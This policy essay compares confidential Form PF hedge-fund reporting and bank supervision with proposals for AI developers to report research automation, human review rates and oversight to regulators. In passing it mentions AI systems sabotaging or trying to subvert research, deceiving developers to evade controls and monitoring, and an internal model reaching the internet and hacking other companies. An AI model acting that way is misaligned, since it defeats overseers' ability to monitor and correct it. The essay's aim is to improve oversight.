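Since October 2015, SEC staff have published quarterly totals from the form in *Private Funds Statistics*, a series that goes back to the start of 2013 and now has more than 140 tables. Staff remove names, combine the figures, and round them or leave them out if they might reveal an individual filer's proprietary information. Readers can find out how much hedge funds have borrowed as a group, but they can't look up the bond fund's figures.

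The totals come out long after the period they describe. The figures for the first quarter of 2025 use filings that the SEC received up to November 13, 2025, more than seven months after the quarter ended. According to Crane Data, which follows money market funds, the figures for the third quarter include filings up to March 13, 2026, more than five months after that quarter ended. The public can use these totals to see how the industry is changing from year to year, but they are of little help to someone trying to follow a crisis.

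OFR publishes its own totals in the *Hedge Fund Monitor*, using only the filings on qualifying hedge funds, while some SEC tables include smaller funds. OFR and the SEC also sort funds differently. OFR, for example, generally calls a fund multi-strategy if less than 75 percent of its assets are in a single strategy. Both revise past figures when advisers correct old filings, but they publish on different dates, so their totals may also differ temporarily.

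Both also screen for extreme values, some of which are filing errors, but they use different methods. OFR excludes from some totals any filings that look wrong. For other totals it uses a standard technique called winsorizing, which replaces the most extreme values with less extreme ones. If nearly every fund has leverage below 10 and one filing implies leverage of 1,000, a winsorized average might count that fund as 10.

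This makes sense for hedge funds because there are many of them and an extreme value is often a typo. There are only a handful of AI developers, and an extreme value could come from the one company whose research had suddenly accelerated. Smoothing it out of the total would hide what readers most wanted to know. SEC staff, by contrast, look for outliers in the confidential data and have built tools to find them, such as funds with unusual performance, exposures or liquidity.

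### The 2024 amendments and four delays

In February 2024 the CFTC and SEC amended the form much more extensively than the SEC had the year before. They had concluded from a decade of filings that it left significant gaps, according to their *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2024). The amendments require large hedge fund advisers to give more detail about each qualifying fund's investments, large positions, borrowing, counterparties and sensitivity to market changes. Advisers must also report on digital assets as an investment strategy.

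Many hedge funds use feeder funds, which collect money from investors and pass it to a master fund that does the trading. The amendments also require advisers to report on most feeder funds separately and to identify other entities through which a fund trades. They put all regular quarterly filers on the same calendar, which would make it easier to compare funds at a given moment.

No adviser has yet had to comply with the new version of the form. The agencies moved the original deadline of March 12, 2025 to June 12, 2025, then to October 1, 2025, and then to October 1, 2026. On August 31, 2026, they moved it again, to July 1, 2027. Until then, advisers can keep using the older version. The requirement to file current reports is already in force, and Alston & Bird's *SEC/CFTC Propose Amendments to Reduce Form PF Reporting Burdens* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, stresses that advisers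 must continue to file them.

The agencies' reasons have changed. At first, they cited practical problems with the timing of filings. They later said they needed time for a full review of the form, following a January 2025 memorandum in which President Trump told agencies to consider postponing recent rules. Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, saw the third delay as an attempt to "buy ourselves more time to write them out of existence", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline*. Seven months later, the agencies proposed removing or narrowing some of the requirements.

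The fourth delay was meant to save advisers from paying to meet requirements that might soon disappear, although many had probably already spent much of the money needed to prepare. The CFTC and SEC announced it in *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026), where they acknowledge that if significant market events happen before July 2027, they and FSOC will not have the new information. They did not ask for public comment first, saying they had good cause to skip that step. A mandatory AI filing could be just as easy to delay, and the public would have trouble judging what it had lost because it would never have seen the data.

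### The April 2026 proposal

The proposal would raise the threshold at which advisers must file from $150 million to $1 billion in private fund assets. It would also raise the threshold for counting as a large hedge fund adviser from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. The SEC estimates the effect as follows, using data from late 2024 and early 2025.

| Share of the total for SEC-registered advisers | Current thresholds | Proposed thresholds |
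|---|---|---|
| Private fund advisers that must file | 70% | 40% |
| Private funds reported on the form | 83% | 68% |
| Private fund assets reported on the form | 96% | 94% |
| Hedge fund advisers that count as large | 26% | 9% |
| Hedge fund assets that large advisers report quarterly | 92% | 81% |
| Hedge fund assets covered by the detailed section on qualifying funds | 84% | 74% |

Raising the general threshold would exempt 43 percent of current filers but only about 2 percent of the assets Form PF covers, because a small number of advisers manage most of the money. The exempted advisers would still have to describe their funds on Form ADV, which is public but less detailed.

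The higher threshold for large hedge fund advisers would deprive regulators of more information. About 65 percent of these advisers would lose that status, so they would file once a year instead of every quarter, skip the detailed section, and no longer have to file current reports. The adviser with $8 billion would be among them. If its bond fund lost a fifth of its value in January, the adviser might not have to report anything about the loss until April of the following year.

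Assets are also an imperfect guide to risk. In 2023 the SEC reasoned that big losses at qualifying hedge funds could signal trouble in the market even if those funds were not the largest or the most indebted. In the 2026 proposal, the agencies acknowledge that too high a threshold could cause officials to miss new trends and learn of stress later. They considered $5 billion, which would have kept 86 percent of hedge fund assets in the quarterly filings and 14 percent of hedge fund advisers in the large category. They chose $10 billion as a better balance between the burden on advisers and the information regulators would lose.

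#### Changes to the questions

The proposal would also shorten the form. Some of the cuts would undo parts of the 2024 amendments before anyone had to comply with them. Advisers would no longer have to report separately on feeder funds that hold almost nothing outside a single master fund, and they would have to identify fewer trading entities. Large hedge fund advisers would stop reporting how much their funds trade in each type of asset and stop giving monthly details of a fund's concentrated exposure to particular assets. If a fund suffered an extraordinary loss, the adviser would instead describe the largest exposure behind it, so officials might learn about a dangerous exposure only after the loss.

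Current reports would change too. Advisers could take the full 72 hours even if they could file sooner. They would not have to report that a fund had failed to meet a demand for collateral or couldn't pay investors who wanted to withdraw. They would still have to report a suspension of withdrawals lasting more than five business days. In 2023, the SEC gave one large, heavily indebted fund's failure to meet a collateral demand as an example of an event that could threaten the wider financial system. The quarterly event reports for private equity would be eliminated.

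Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who supports the proposal, thinks the form has drifted from its main purpose of helping FSOC watch for risks to the financial system. Peirce (2026), in *"PF" Stands for Please Fix*, notes that the thresholds haven't changed since 2011, while the assets reported on the form have more than tripled since 2013. As the industry grew, more advisers crossed thresholds that the agencies had meant to cover a fairly small group. The proposal would require SEC staff to review the thresholds about every five years. A threshold for AI developers would probably need review much more often, particularly one like ARI's that depends on a fixed amount of computing power.

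#### Prospects for a final rule

The public had until June 23, 2026 to comment. The law firm McDermott expected the agencies to adopt a final rule before October 1 (*SEC, CFTC propose streamlined Form PF*), but they don't appear to have done so as of early December. According to AIMA's *Form PF Compliance Date Extended for 4th Time* (2026), the new compliance date has led the hedge fund industry to expect a final rule by the end of June 2027. The agencies have suggested giving advisers 12 months to comply after the rule is adopted. If they keep to that and don't finish until June 2027, they will probably have to delay the 2024 amendments a fifth time. Otherwise, advisers would have to switch to one new version of the form in July 2027 and another a year later.

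## The case for reporting AI research automation to regulators only

Officials who want to know how much AI is speeding up AI research have to get the figures from the companies doing the research. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call this speedup the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in AI capability. (Language models drafted most of the text under the direction of human researchers, and the research organization RAND published it.) They expect that outsiders' estimates of automation based on indirect signs would be far less reliable. But no company has much reason to release its figures while its rivals withhold theirs.

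Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies could solve this problem with voluntary commitments, or that the government could arrange for them to share information. Supporters of mandatory confidential filing go further, arguing that a legal duty would make every large developer report at the same time and that confidentiality would keep the figures from competitors. They compare confidential filing with current practice, in which nobody outside the company sees most of these figures, while critics tend to compare it with public filing.

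### What ARI proposes

Americans for Responsible Innovation published its blueprint for federal AI law on August 10, 2026. Besides confidential filing, the blueprint calls for the government to set minimum standards for the safety frameworks that developers publish, and to examine developers to check that they follow them. Each framework would have to cover five areas of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

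Research automation is the only one of the five areas with its own filings. ARI singles it out because faster research could bring forward the dangers in every other area, and models could eventually change faster than the government can update its standards. ARI also expects human oversight to shrink as automation grows, which would make reporting harder to set up later. Experts disagree about whether automated research will accelerate out of control or stall, and ARI wants officials to see the evidence as it accumulates.

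Only the few covered developers would file reports. They are defined partly by a computing threshold, which ARI expects to become less useful as companies learn to train capable models with less computing power. The regulator would therefore review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. The rules would apply to models a company uses only internally as well as to those it releases.

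#### The quarterly filing

Suppose a covered developer's AI agents, working on their own, use 20 percent of its research computing in one quarter, and its staff check 60 percent of what the agents produce. The developer would report both figures in its quarterly filing. ARI wants filings based on measures like these because an examiner can check them against the company's records. A developer could also estimate how many hours its researchers would have needed to do the agents' work, but ARI would treat this estimate only as a supplement, since nobody can audit it properly.

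The figure of 60 percent doesn't show whether the checking is any good. A tired employee could approve hundreds of changes an hour without understanding them. ARI would therefore have each filing also report the state of human review against a test of meaningful oversight, which includes these conditions:

- People can step in before an AI system's work feeds into the wider research, and they actually do.
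- The work arrives slowly enough, and in small enough amounts, for a supervisor to properly assess each automated action.
- The supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
- The rules for review keep people in material control of the decisions the system makes on its own.

The condition about assessing each action is so demanding that a company running thousands of agents would probably fail it even if its staff carefully checked a large sample of the agents' work. If every covered developer failed, the regulator would have to rely on the percentages to tell which one was worst. The regulator could fix this, because ARI would leave the detailed measurement rules to it.

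#### The material-change filing

In May, the developer starts using a much better model internally. Within weeks, agents are using 45 percent of the developer's research computing, and staff are checking only 15 percent of the output. The next quarterly filing wouldn't reach officials until the summer, but ARI would require the developer to file within four business days of discovering a material shift. The developer would have to report auditable measures of the change and any steps its own safety framework required in response.

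The timing of reports matters because companies can use a model internally before outsiders hear of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If companies filed only quarterly, a model could transform a company's research and go on sale before the regulator had read anything about it.

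#### What the public would see

ARI divides the data into four categories but names only one, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. The public would get summaries of the data in that category, because ARI considers it less commercially sensitive than the rest and more useful to outsiders. The government would also publish an annual report on research automation that combined the developers' figures. Everything else would stay confidential.

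ARI's filings would therefore work much more like Form PF than like the public 10-Q and 8-K on which ARI models them. This difference affects who would catch a false filing. Investors, journalists, short sellers and rival companies all read a 10-Q, and many of them would profit from finding a mistake, whereas only officials would read most of an ARI filing.

That makes ARI's examiners essential. They would be a standing team, modeled on bank supervision, that works alongside government staff who test the models. ARI wants both because each can catch something the other would miss. Tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing about it, while examiners can find out that the company never ran the tests its framework promised. If a filing looked wrong, the regulator could examine the company's internal records or send in a government-accredited private firm.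 Examiners would rotate between companies, and the law would restrict them from taking jobs at the companies they had examined.

A developer would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep records, but not for errors it corrected in good faith. ARI also says no developer would be penalized solely for making a truthful disclosure. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

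### Fourteen possible measures

ARI doesn't give a full list of what developers would report. Chan and colleagues give the fullest list of what they could report. They propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects, and rate how sensitive each would be for a company to share and how feasible it would be to collect.

| Measure | Sensitivity | Feasibility | Suggested for confidential reporting |
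|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on tests of research skills | Low | High | No |
| Comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams on research tasks | Low to moderate | Moderate | No |
| Tests of whether the company would catch an AI system told to sabotage its research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | No |
| Tests for misaligned behavior, such as sabotage or cheating on tasks | Low to moderate | High | No |
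| Yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given performance | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | No |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Low | High | No |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | High | Low to moderate | Yes |
| How researchers divide their time | Low to moderate | Moderate | No |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of human review | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | No |
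| Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | No |
| Computing power by activity | High | Moderate to high | Yes |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Moderate | High | Yes |
| What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | No |

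Chan and colleagues suggest four measures for confidential reporting to governments, including the only two they rate as highly sensitive. They call the four promising candidates but don't explain why they left out others, such as defects and permission lists, that they rate as more sensitive than one of the four, the computing share of spending.

A company would measure AI's role in high-stakes decisions by surveying its researchers whenever it made a major choice, such as launching a large training run, moving computing power between teams or releasing a model. It might ask them whether AI proposed the options, whether people adopted its recommendation without much change, and what oversight they exercised. The answers would reveal a lot about the company's strategy. They could also be inaccurate, because researchers might play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

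Reports of subversion incidents would describe what the AI system tried to do, how the company found out, how much damage the attempt did or could have done, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Companies would have to agree on what counts as subversion, and they could report only the attempts they detected.

Because computing power is expensive, companies already track it closely, and the main work would be sorting it by activity. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power that a company's own AI agents use with the computing power that serves customers. If the agents' use doubles while customers' use stays flat, AI is probably doing more of the research, whereas if both double, the company has probably just grown.

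Computing as a share of research spending is the easiest of the four to calculate but also the easiest to misread. If a company spends $6 billion on research computing and $2 billion on staff and other research costs, computing makes up 75 percent of the total. If AI lets the company cut the other costs to $1 billion, the share rises to about 86 percent. But the share would also rise, to about 88 percent, if the company kept all its staff and spent another $8 billion on a single training run. A regulator that also saw computing broken down by activity could tell the two cases apart.

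Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together. They would worry, for example, if AI took a larger role in important decisions while defects in its work became more common. This strengthens the case for confidential filing, because someone has to compare several sensitive figures from the same company, and a company is very unlikely to publish them all. Even an office with all 14 measures could struggle to work out how much AI was speeding up research.

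Companies often publish good results without being required to. Chan and colleagues expect developers with strong test scores to share them for marketing and recruiting, and those with weak scores to leave them out or choose which to report. A developer that is good at catching sabotage has a similar reason to publish its results. Mandatory filing would give regulators the bad results too.

The ratings also cast some doubt on ARI's view that safety, evaluation and oversight data are less commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues agree about most test results, but they rate defects and subversion incidents as moderately to highly sensitive, because disclosing them could damage confidence in a company's products and reveal specific weaknesses. If ARI's public summaries left out everything sensitive, they might cover test results but include little about what went wrong in the company's research.

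### What developers already have to report

Confidential reporting on internal AI use has already begun at the state level. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their most advanced models. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a similar rule. The governor signed an amended version of the act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The reports will go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks.

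| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it has happened |
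| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Annual report with anonymized totals on incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 |

Both laws apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. ARI's test uses spending on training instead of revenue. A new company that raised billions from investors, built a very capable model and used it only for its own research might have to file under ARI's plan but not have to send summaries of internal risk to either state.

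The bigger difference is that state officials get a company's conclusions about catastrophic risk, whereas ARI would give federal officials figures from which to draw their own. Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A developer whose AI agents did 90 percent of its research could truthfully report that it had found no such risk, and neither law would require it to mention the 90 percent.

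The incident rules come closer to one of Chan and colleagues' measures. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. They would not have to report many lesser attempts at subversion. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

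#### Which parts stay confidential

California exempts developers' summaries of risk from internal use, and their incident reports, from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. The legislature justified this secrecy by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. It did not argue that secrecy would make companies more honest. Officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not provide for sharing the summaries in this way. New York's law lets that state's office share both with other government bodies.

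New York also meant to exempt both from its public records law, but the version of the amendment introduced in the Assembly in January 2026 appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts reports on internal use that developers make under section 1421, which covers published documents, although the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably recognize what the legislature intended, but a company deciding how much to put in writing might want more certainty. Congress would need to draft any federal exemption more carefully.

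Both states also require developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new model, a transparency report. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security from either document, but they must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

The European Union relies more on reports to regulators than California does. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that California makes developers publish information that the EU AI Act has them give directly to the authorities. Developers can also sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, the code requires signatories to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the risks that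 remain. The Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets in the information they receive.

Maheshwari and colleagues designed a single risk report that a company could use in California, New York and the EU. The company would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue in it that the model was safe to use. They intend the indicators on insider threats mainly for regulators, not for public summaries, because a company that described its weak points publicly could help the people it was worried about.

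These laws weaken the objection that confidential AI reporting is untested in principle or impossible to set up. Companies already have to write regular, confidential reports about internal use, and a federal law could add figures on automation to that routine. Under ARI's plan, a company that complied with the federal law would also satisfy any state rule that covered the same conduct and was no stricter.

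### Why secrecy might make filings more honest

Bank supervisors have long argued that confidentiality encourages candor. In *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008), Edward Simpson Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, frames this more precisely as a problem of incentives, arguing that publishing examination results would make it harder for supervisors to collect the information.

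A supervisor can't see everything that happens inside a bank, so it has to rely partly on what the bank tells it. A bank that admits to a problem must then deal with the supervisor, and also with investors and customers if the supervisor publishes what it learns. Publication hardly matters to a healthy bank, but it may lead a troubled bank to hide the truth. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) points out that the supervisor would then lose information when it needed it most.

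They make an exception for the 2009 stress test, in which the government checked whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession. The test was meant to restore investors' confidence, so the government had to publish the results. The same distinction could apply to AI. Prescott's argument supports secrecy if officials want to find out what is happening inside companies. But to reassure the public that people still control AI research, officials will have to publish something, and ARI's public summaries on safety and oversight fit that purpose.

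#### Why silence can give a company away

Prescott also argues that letting banks publish their own ratings would have the same effect as making supervisors publish them. To apply this argument to AI, suppose five developers have human review rates of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent, and customers prefer more review. If no developer publishes its rate, customers assume that each is at the average of 50, so the developers at 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Customers then know that the other three average 30, so the developer at 50 publishes too. The remaining two average 20, so the developer at 30 also publishes. Customers can then work out that the one developer that hasn't published has the lowest rate.

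If this happened, a confidential filing would protect nobody, and the company at 10 percent would be tempted to lie to the regulator. Bank regulators prevent this by forbidding banks to disclose their ratings. ARI proposes no such ban for AI developers, and Form PF has none for hedge fund advisers. But the argument assumes that companies can't publish false figures and that everyone agrees on which figures are good. High automation might please investors and alarm regulators, so a developer might prefer not to give either a precise figure. Outsiders could then infer much less from a company's silence.

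#### A worked example

Return to the developer whose staff now check only 15 percent of its agents' work. It can report this truthfully or file a higher number. The truth will cost it something, and a false figure will cost it a fine if the regulator finds out. If the company cares only about money, it will tell the truth when

loss from disclosure < chance of being caught × fine

Suppose a company that lies to the regulator has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined $200 million. Lying then costs it $20 million on average, so it will tell the truth only if that costs less than $20 million. If the figure will be made public, telling the truth costs the company $50 million because customers leave, so it understates the problem. If only the regulator will see the figure, telling the truth costs $5 million, mostly in staff time spent answering questions, so the company reports truthfully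 even though the fine and the chance of being caught are the same.

The numbers are invented, but the formula shows how little the existing penalties might achieve on their own. With the same 10 percent chance of being caught, California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation would deter a company from lying only if reporting truthfully cost it less than $100,000. New York's $3 million for later violations would raise that threshold to $300,000. The real deterrent is stronger, because a company caught lying would also damage its reputation and might have committed several violations. But these fines are small for companies with over $500 million in revenue. The developer in the example loses $5 million even when it files confidentially, so the fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter it from lying.

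#### Catching more false reports instead

The regulator could publish the developer's figures and still get honest reports if it raised the chance of detection above 25 percent, because a quarter of the $200 million fine is $50 million. It could also leave the chance at 10 percent and raise the fine above $500 million.

Hamid Mehran, a financial economist, and Chester Spatt, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argue for higher penalties in *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). They note that Prescott's analysis already assumes that banks have reasons to mislead supervisors even when the information is kept secret, so the government needs penalties whether or not it publishes. The analysis also leaves out any benefit the public might get from seeing the information. If that benefit is real, they argue, the government should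 publish more and punish dishonesty more severely.

This is a good reply, but how well it applies to AI depends on the measure. Companies keep detailed records of their computing power and spending, and an examiner who could see those records would probably catch a false figure more than a quarter of the time. The main reason to keep such figures secret is therefore that competitors could use them. The candor argument is stronger for measures that depend on judgment, such as AI's role in high-stakes decisions or whether an incident counts as subversion. Even excellent examiners would find it very hard to prove that a company's researchers had played down AI's part in a decision.

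Supporters of confidential filing also have to consider how fear of punishment by the regulator affects what gets reported, since keeping a report from the public does not remove that fear. ProMarket's *Fear of Punishment Distorts Bank Financial Reporting* (2022) argues that regulators who expect banks to disclose bad business decisions overlook the incentives of the employees who would have to disclose them.

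AI developers could have more to fear from officials than from customers. ARI's promise not to penalize truthful disclosure would help, but a truthful filing could still lead to an examination, extra reporting or stricter standards. In an emergency, officials could order a company to stop using a model internally, although the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they went to court. If the developer in the example expected these consequences to cost it $30 million, it would understate the problem even in a confidential filing, unless the regulator raised the developer's chance of being caught above 15 percent.

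## The case for publishing the data

Under ARI's plan, a small group of officials would know how much of each company's research was done by AI. Everyone else would have to trust them to read the figures correctly and act on them. Supporters of publication think outside researchers need the figures to test what companies and officials conclude from them, and legislators need them for public debate. Confidential access wouldn't help legislators much. Congress can get Form PF filings only if it agrees to keep them confidential, so a senator couldn't cite one when arguing for a bill.

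### What the Institute for Progress recommends

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' report in August 2026, generally prefers public disclosure. It argues that automated research could speed up AI progress with little warning and that people outside the companies know too little to prepare.

Outsiders can't settle whether a speedup has begun. According to IFP, Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models put AI progress on a steeper path, while Epoch AI, an independent research group, had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP notes that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims that full automation is close and would be dangerous. IFP argues that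 policymakers need more than open letters and companies' private studies to evaluate such claims properly.

IFP sorts the information it wants companies to publish into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Would IFP require it by law? |
|---|---|---|
| General AI capabilities and the science of AI | How well internal models handle long or messy tasks; how much capability improves with more computing power | No |
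| AI's ability to do AI research | Test scores for coding, proposing and running experiments, and managing research projects | No |
| Each company's use of AI in research | Changes in research staff; how often people review each type of task; computing power by activity; the gap between internal and public models | No |
| Risk management and incidents | Safety frameworks, what the company does to follow them, and incidents arising from automated research | Yes |
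| Model behavior specifications | Documents that describe the values and rules a model is meant to follow | Yes |

IFP has two replies to the worry that such information is too sensitive to publish. It thinks most or all of the leading companies in the US and China already understand the general technical findings, so publishing them would hardly change who is ahead. It also argues that the extraordinary public interest in individual companies' automation figures outweighs commercial concerns. It would make exceptions for some cutting-edge breakthroughs, especially ones that foreign companies haven't made, and it accepts that some particularly sensitive information might go only to the government.

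The first reply is plausible for the broad relationship between computing power and capability, which every large developer has studied. It doesn't cover a figure like one company's human review rate, which rivals may not know. The second reply is a judgment about priorities, and others disagree. IFP, for example, wants companies to publish how much computing power they use for each activity, one of the figures Chan and colleagues suggest reporting confidentially.

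#### Norms and laws

IFP hopes companies will publish the first three categories voluntarily, as they once published much of their research. In 2020 OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data, and in 2022 Google published detailed findings on how computing power, data and model design affect capability. IFP wants employees to press their companies to return to this norm, partly through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

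Relying on volunteers is in tension with one of IFP's own tests for a good policy, that it shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. But IFP also wants to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, which may be why it doesn't propose a mandate.

IFP does want Congress to legislate on risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and model behavior specifications. It points out that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. It thinks three bills already in Congress would do most of what is needed:

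- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers explain publicly how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model internally. They would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on some models that companies use only internally, including any that had shown, unprompted, an ability to materially accelerate AI research.
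- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report security vulnerabilities, violations of the law or dangers to the public.

Congress would need a further law to make companies publish their model behavior specifications. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish theirs.

IFP and ARI therefore disagree less than their general positions suggest. Both would have companies report incidents to the government and publish their safety frameworks. They differ mainly over who should see the automation figures and whether the law should require them.

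### Supervisors who don't have to show their work

Critics of bank secrecy worry at least as much about the supervisors as about the banks. Peter Conti-Brown, co-author of a history of bank supervision, argues in Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information* (2019) that public accountability is "almost completely missing" from the system. Examiners may discover that a bank is discriminating by race or cheating poor customers with fees, and they often choose not to disclose it. Investors buy bank shares without information that other companies must disclose. Historians can't study old mistakes because the agencies' lawyers have refused to release some records more than a century old.

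Conti-Brown offers three remedies. Regulators could abolish CSI, publish ratings or redacted examination reports, or release everything after a delay, as the Federal Reserve does with its monetary policy deliberations after five years. Conti-Brown prefers a delay of years but would accept decades. The OCC's 2026 proposal on records at least 25 years old comes close to the longer delay.

Two bank lawyers and a former Treasury official, who say they usually disagree about policy, make a similar case in *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows* (Gannon, Steele and Tahyar, in the newsletter Open Banker). They complain that supervisors "almost never have to show their work" and regularly use confidentiality to protect their own staff. Some people accuse supervisors of being too close to the banks and others accuse them of pursuing political goals, but outsiders can't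 tell who is right because the evidence is secret. The bank failures of 2023 raised the same questions about how well supervisors had done their job.

They also reject the idea that CSI is government property. In one case they describe, an FDIC employee stole copies of banks' plans for winding themselves down in a crisis. A court concluded that the FDIC had lost only the thumb drives that held the copies, and prosecutors moved to dismiss the case after a 2020 Supreme Court ruling on what counts as property. If Congress wanted to punish people who leaked AI companies' filings, creating a specific offense would be safer than relying on theft law.

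The criticism applies to AI wherever officials have to use judgment. Suppose a regulator learns that the share of a company's research computing used by AI agents has risen from 20 to 45 percent, and decides that no action is needed. If the decision is wrong, an outside expert who would have spotted the mistake can't do so without seeing the figures. Officials new to the subject would probably make more mistakes than bank examiners, who can draw on well over a century of experience.

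Gannon and colleagues would still keep some things confidential, including trade secrets and matters of national security. AI developers would surely claim that their computing figures fall into both categories. The Open Banker argument therefore supports publishing officials' conclusions and actions much more strongly than publishing companies' filings. Releasing each filing after two years might address some of the remaining concerns, since the regulator would let outsiders judge its decisions without revealing much current information to rivals. But if AI research did accelerate, outsiders might find a serious error far too late to correct it.

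### The published stress tests of 2009

On May 7, 2009, supervisors broke with their usual secrecy and published each bank's results from a stress test of the 19 largest banks. The test, which the Treasury had announced in February, measured whether each bank had enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses. The supervisors assumed that loans would lose 9.1 percent of their value over two years, a higher rate than US commercial banks had suffered over any two years since at least 1921, including during the Great Depression.

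According to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's audit agency, most of the 19 had initially calculated that they wouldn't need more capital, but the test found that ten of the 19 needed a total of $74.6 billion more. By November those ten had raised $76.6 billion. Nine met their targets without new government money, while GMAC, a car lender, needed another $3.8 billion from the Treasury.

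Investors also became more willing to put money into banks. US banks and savings institutions issued $63 billion of new common shares in the second quarter of 2009, compared with $0.2 billion in the first quarter and $56 billion in all of 2008. Between the start of May and the start of June, the average yearly cost of insuring the debt of 12 of the tested banks against default fell from 4.2 percent of the amount insured to about 2.5 percent. However, it had already fallen from 6.1 percent in March, so the results can't explain the whole recovery. GAO concludes only that publication may have helped, since many other things move markets.

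#### What investors learned

An event study gives better evidence about the results. Researchers predict how a share should have moved on a given day and treat any difference from its actual movement as a sign that investors learned something new. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) describes a study of four events: the announcement of the tests, a clarification of the government's plans, the publication of the method, and the results.

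The shares of the ten banks that needed capital had fallen well behind the others before the government announced the tests, so investors had largely worked out which banks were weak. They did not yet know how large the shortfalls were. When the results came out, shares in the ten banks rose relative to the other nine, perhaps because investors had feared larger shortfalls. After adjusting for what investors had expected, Morgan and two co-authors found that banks with larger shortfalls did worse.

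The clarification in late February also helped the weaker banks. Officials said they wouldn't use the results as a reason to nationalize banks, and set out the terms on which the Treasury would provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. By the time investors saw the shortfalls, they knew the government would fill them if necessary. Publishing the same numbers without that promise might have gone much worse, and some bankers told GAO they feared this would happen if future results came out in normal times.

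Congress made publication of stress test results permanent in 2010, when it required the Federal Reserve to test large banks every year and release a summary. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found that these tests produce information about both the tested banks and the industry as a whole. When the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from a pandemic test in 2020, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argued in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that this would weaken the tests' credibility and risk instability. Bank supervision therefore combines regulator-only reporting with publication. A large bank's CAMELS rating is secret, but the Federal Reserve publishes its estimate of how the bank would fare in a severe recession.

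#### A number with no remedy

A bank that learns it is $2 billion short of capital can sell $2 billion of shares, but a research speedup has no comparable remedy. If one AI company reported a speedup of 3, investors might reward it for the same speedup that worried officials. Rivals might buy more computing power or let their agents work with less supervision to catch up.

Some of the other figures are more like a capital shortfall. A company whose staff check only 15 percent of its agents' work can hire more reviewers or give the agents less to do, and customers and employees could press it to do so. The 2009 tests therefore support publishing measures of oversight more than publishing measures of speed. They also suggest that before officials publish a bad figure, they should decide what the company has to do about it and by when.

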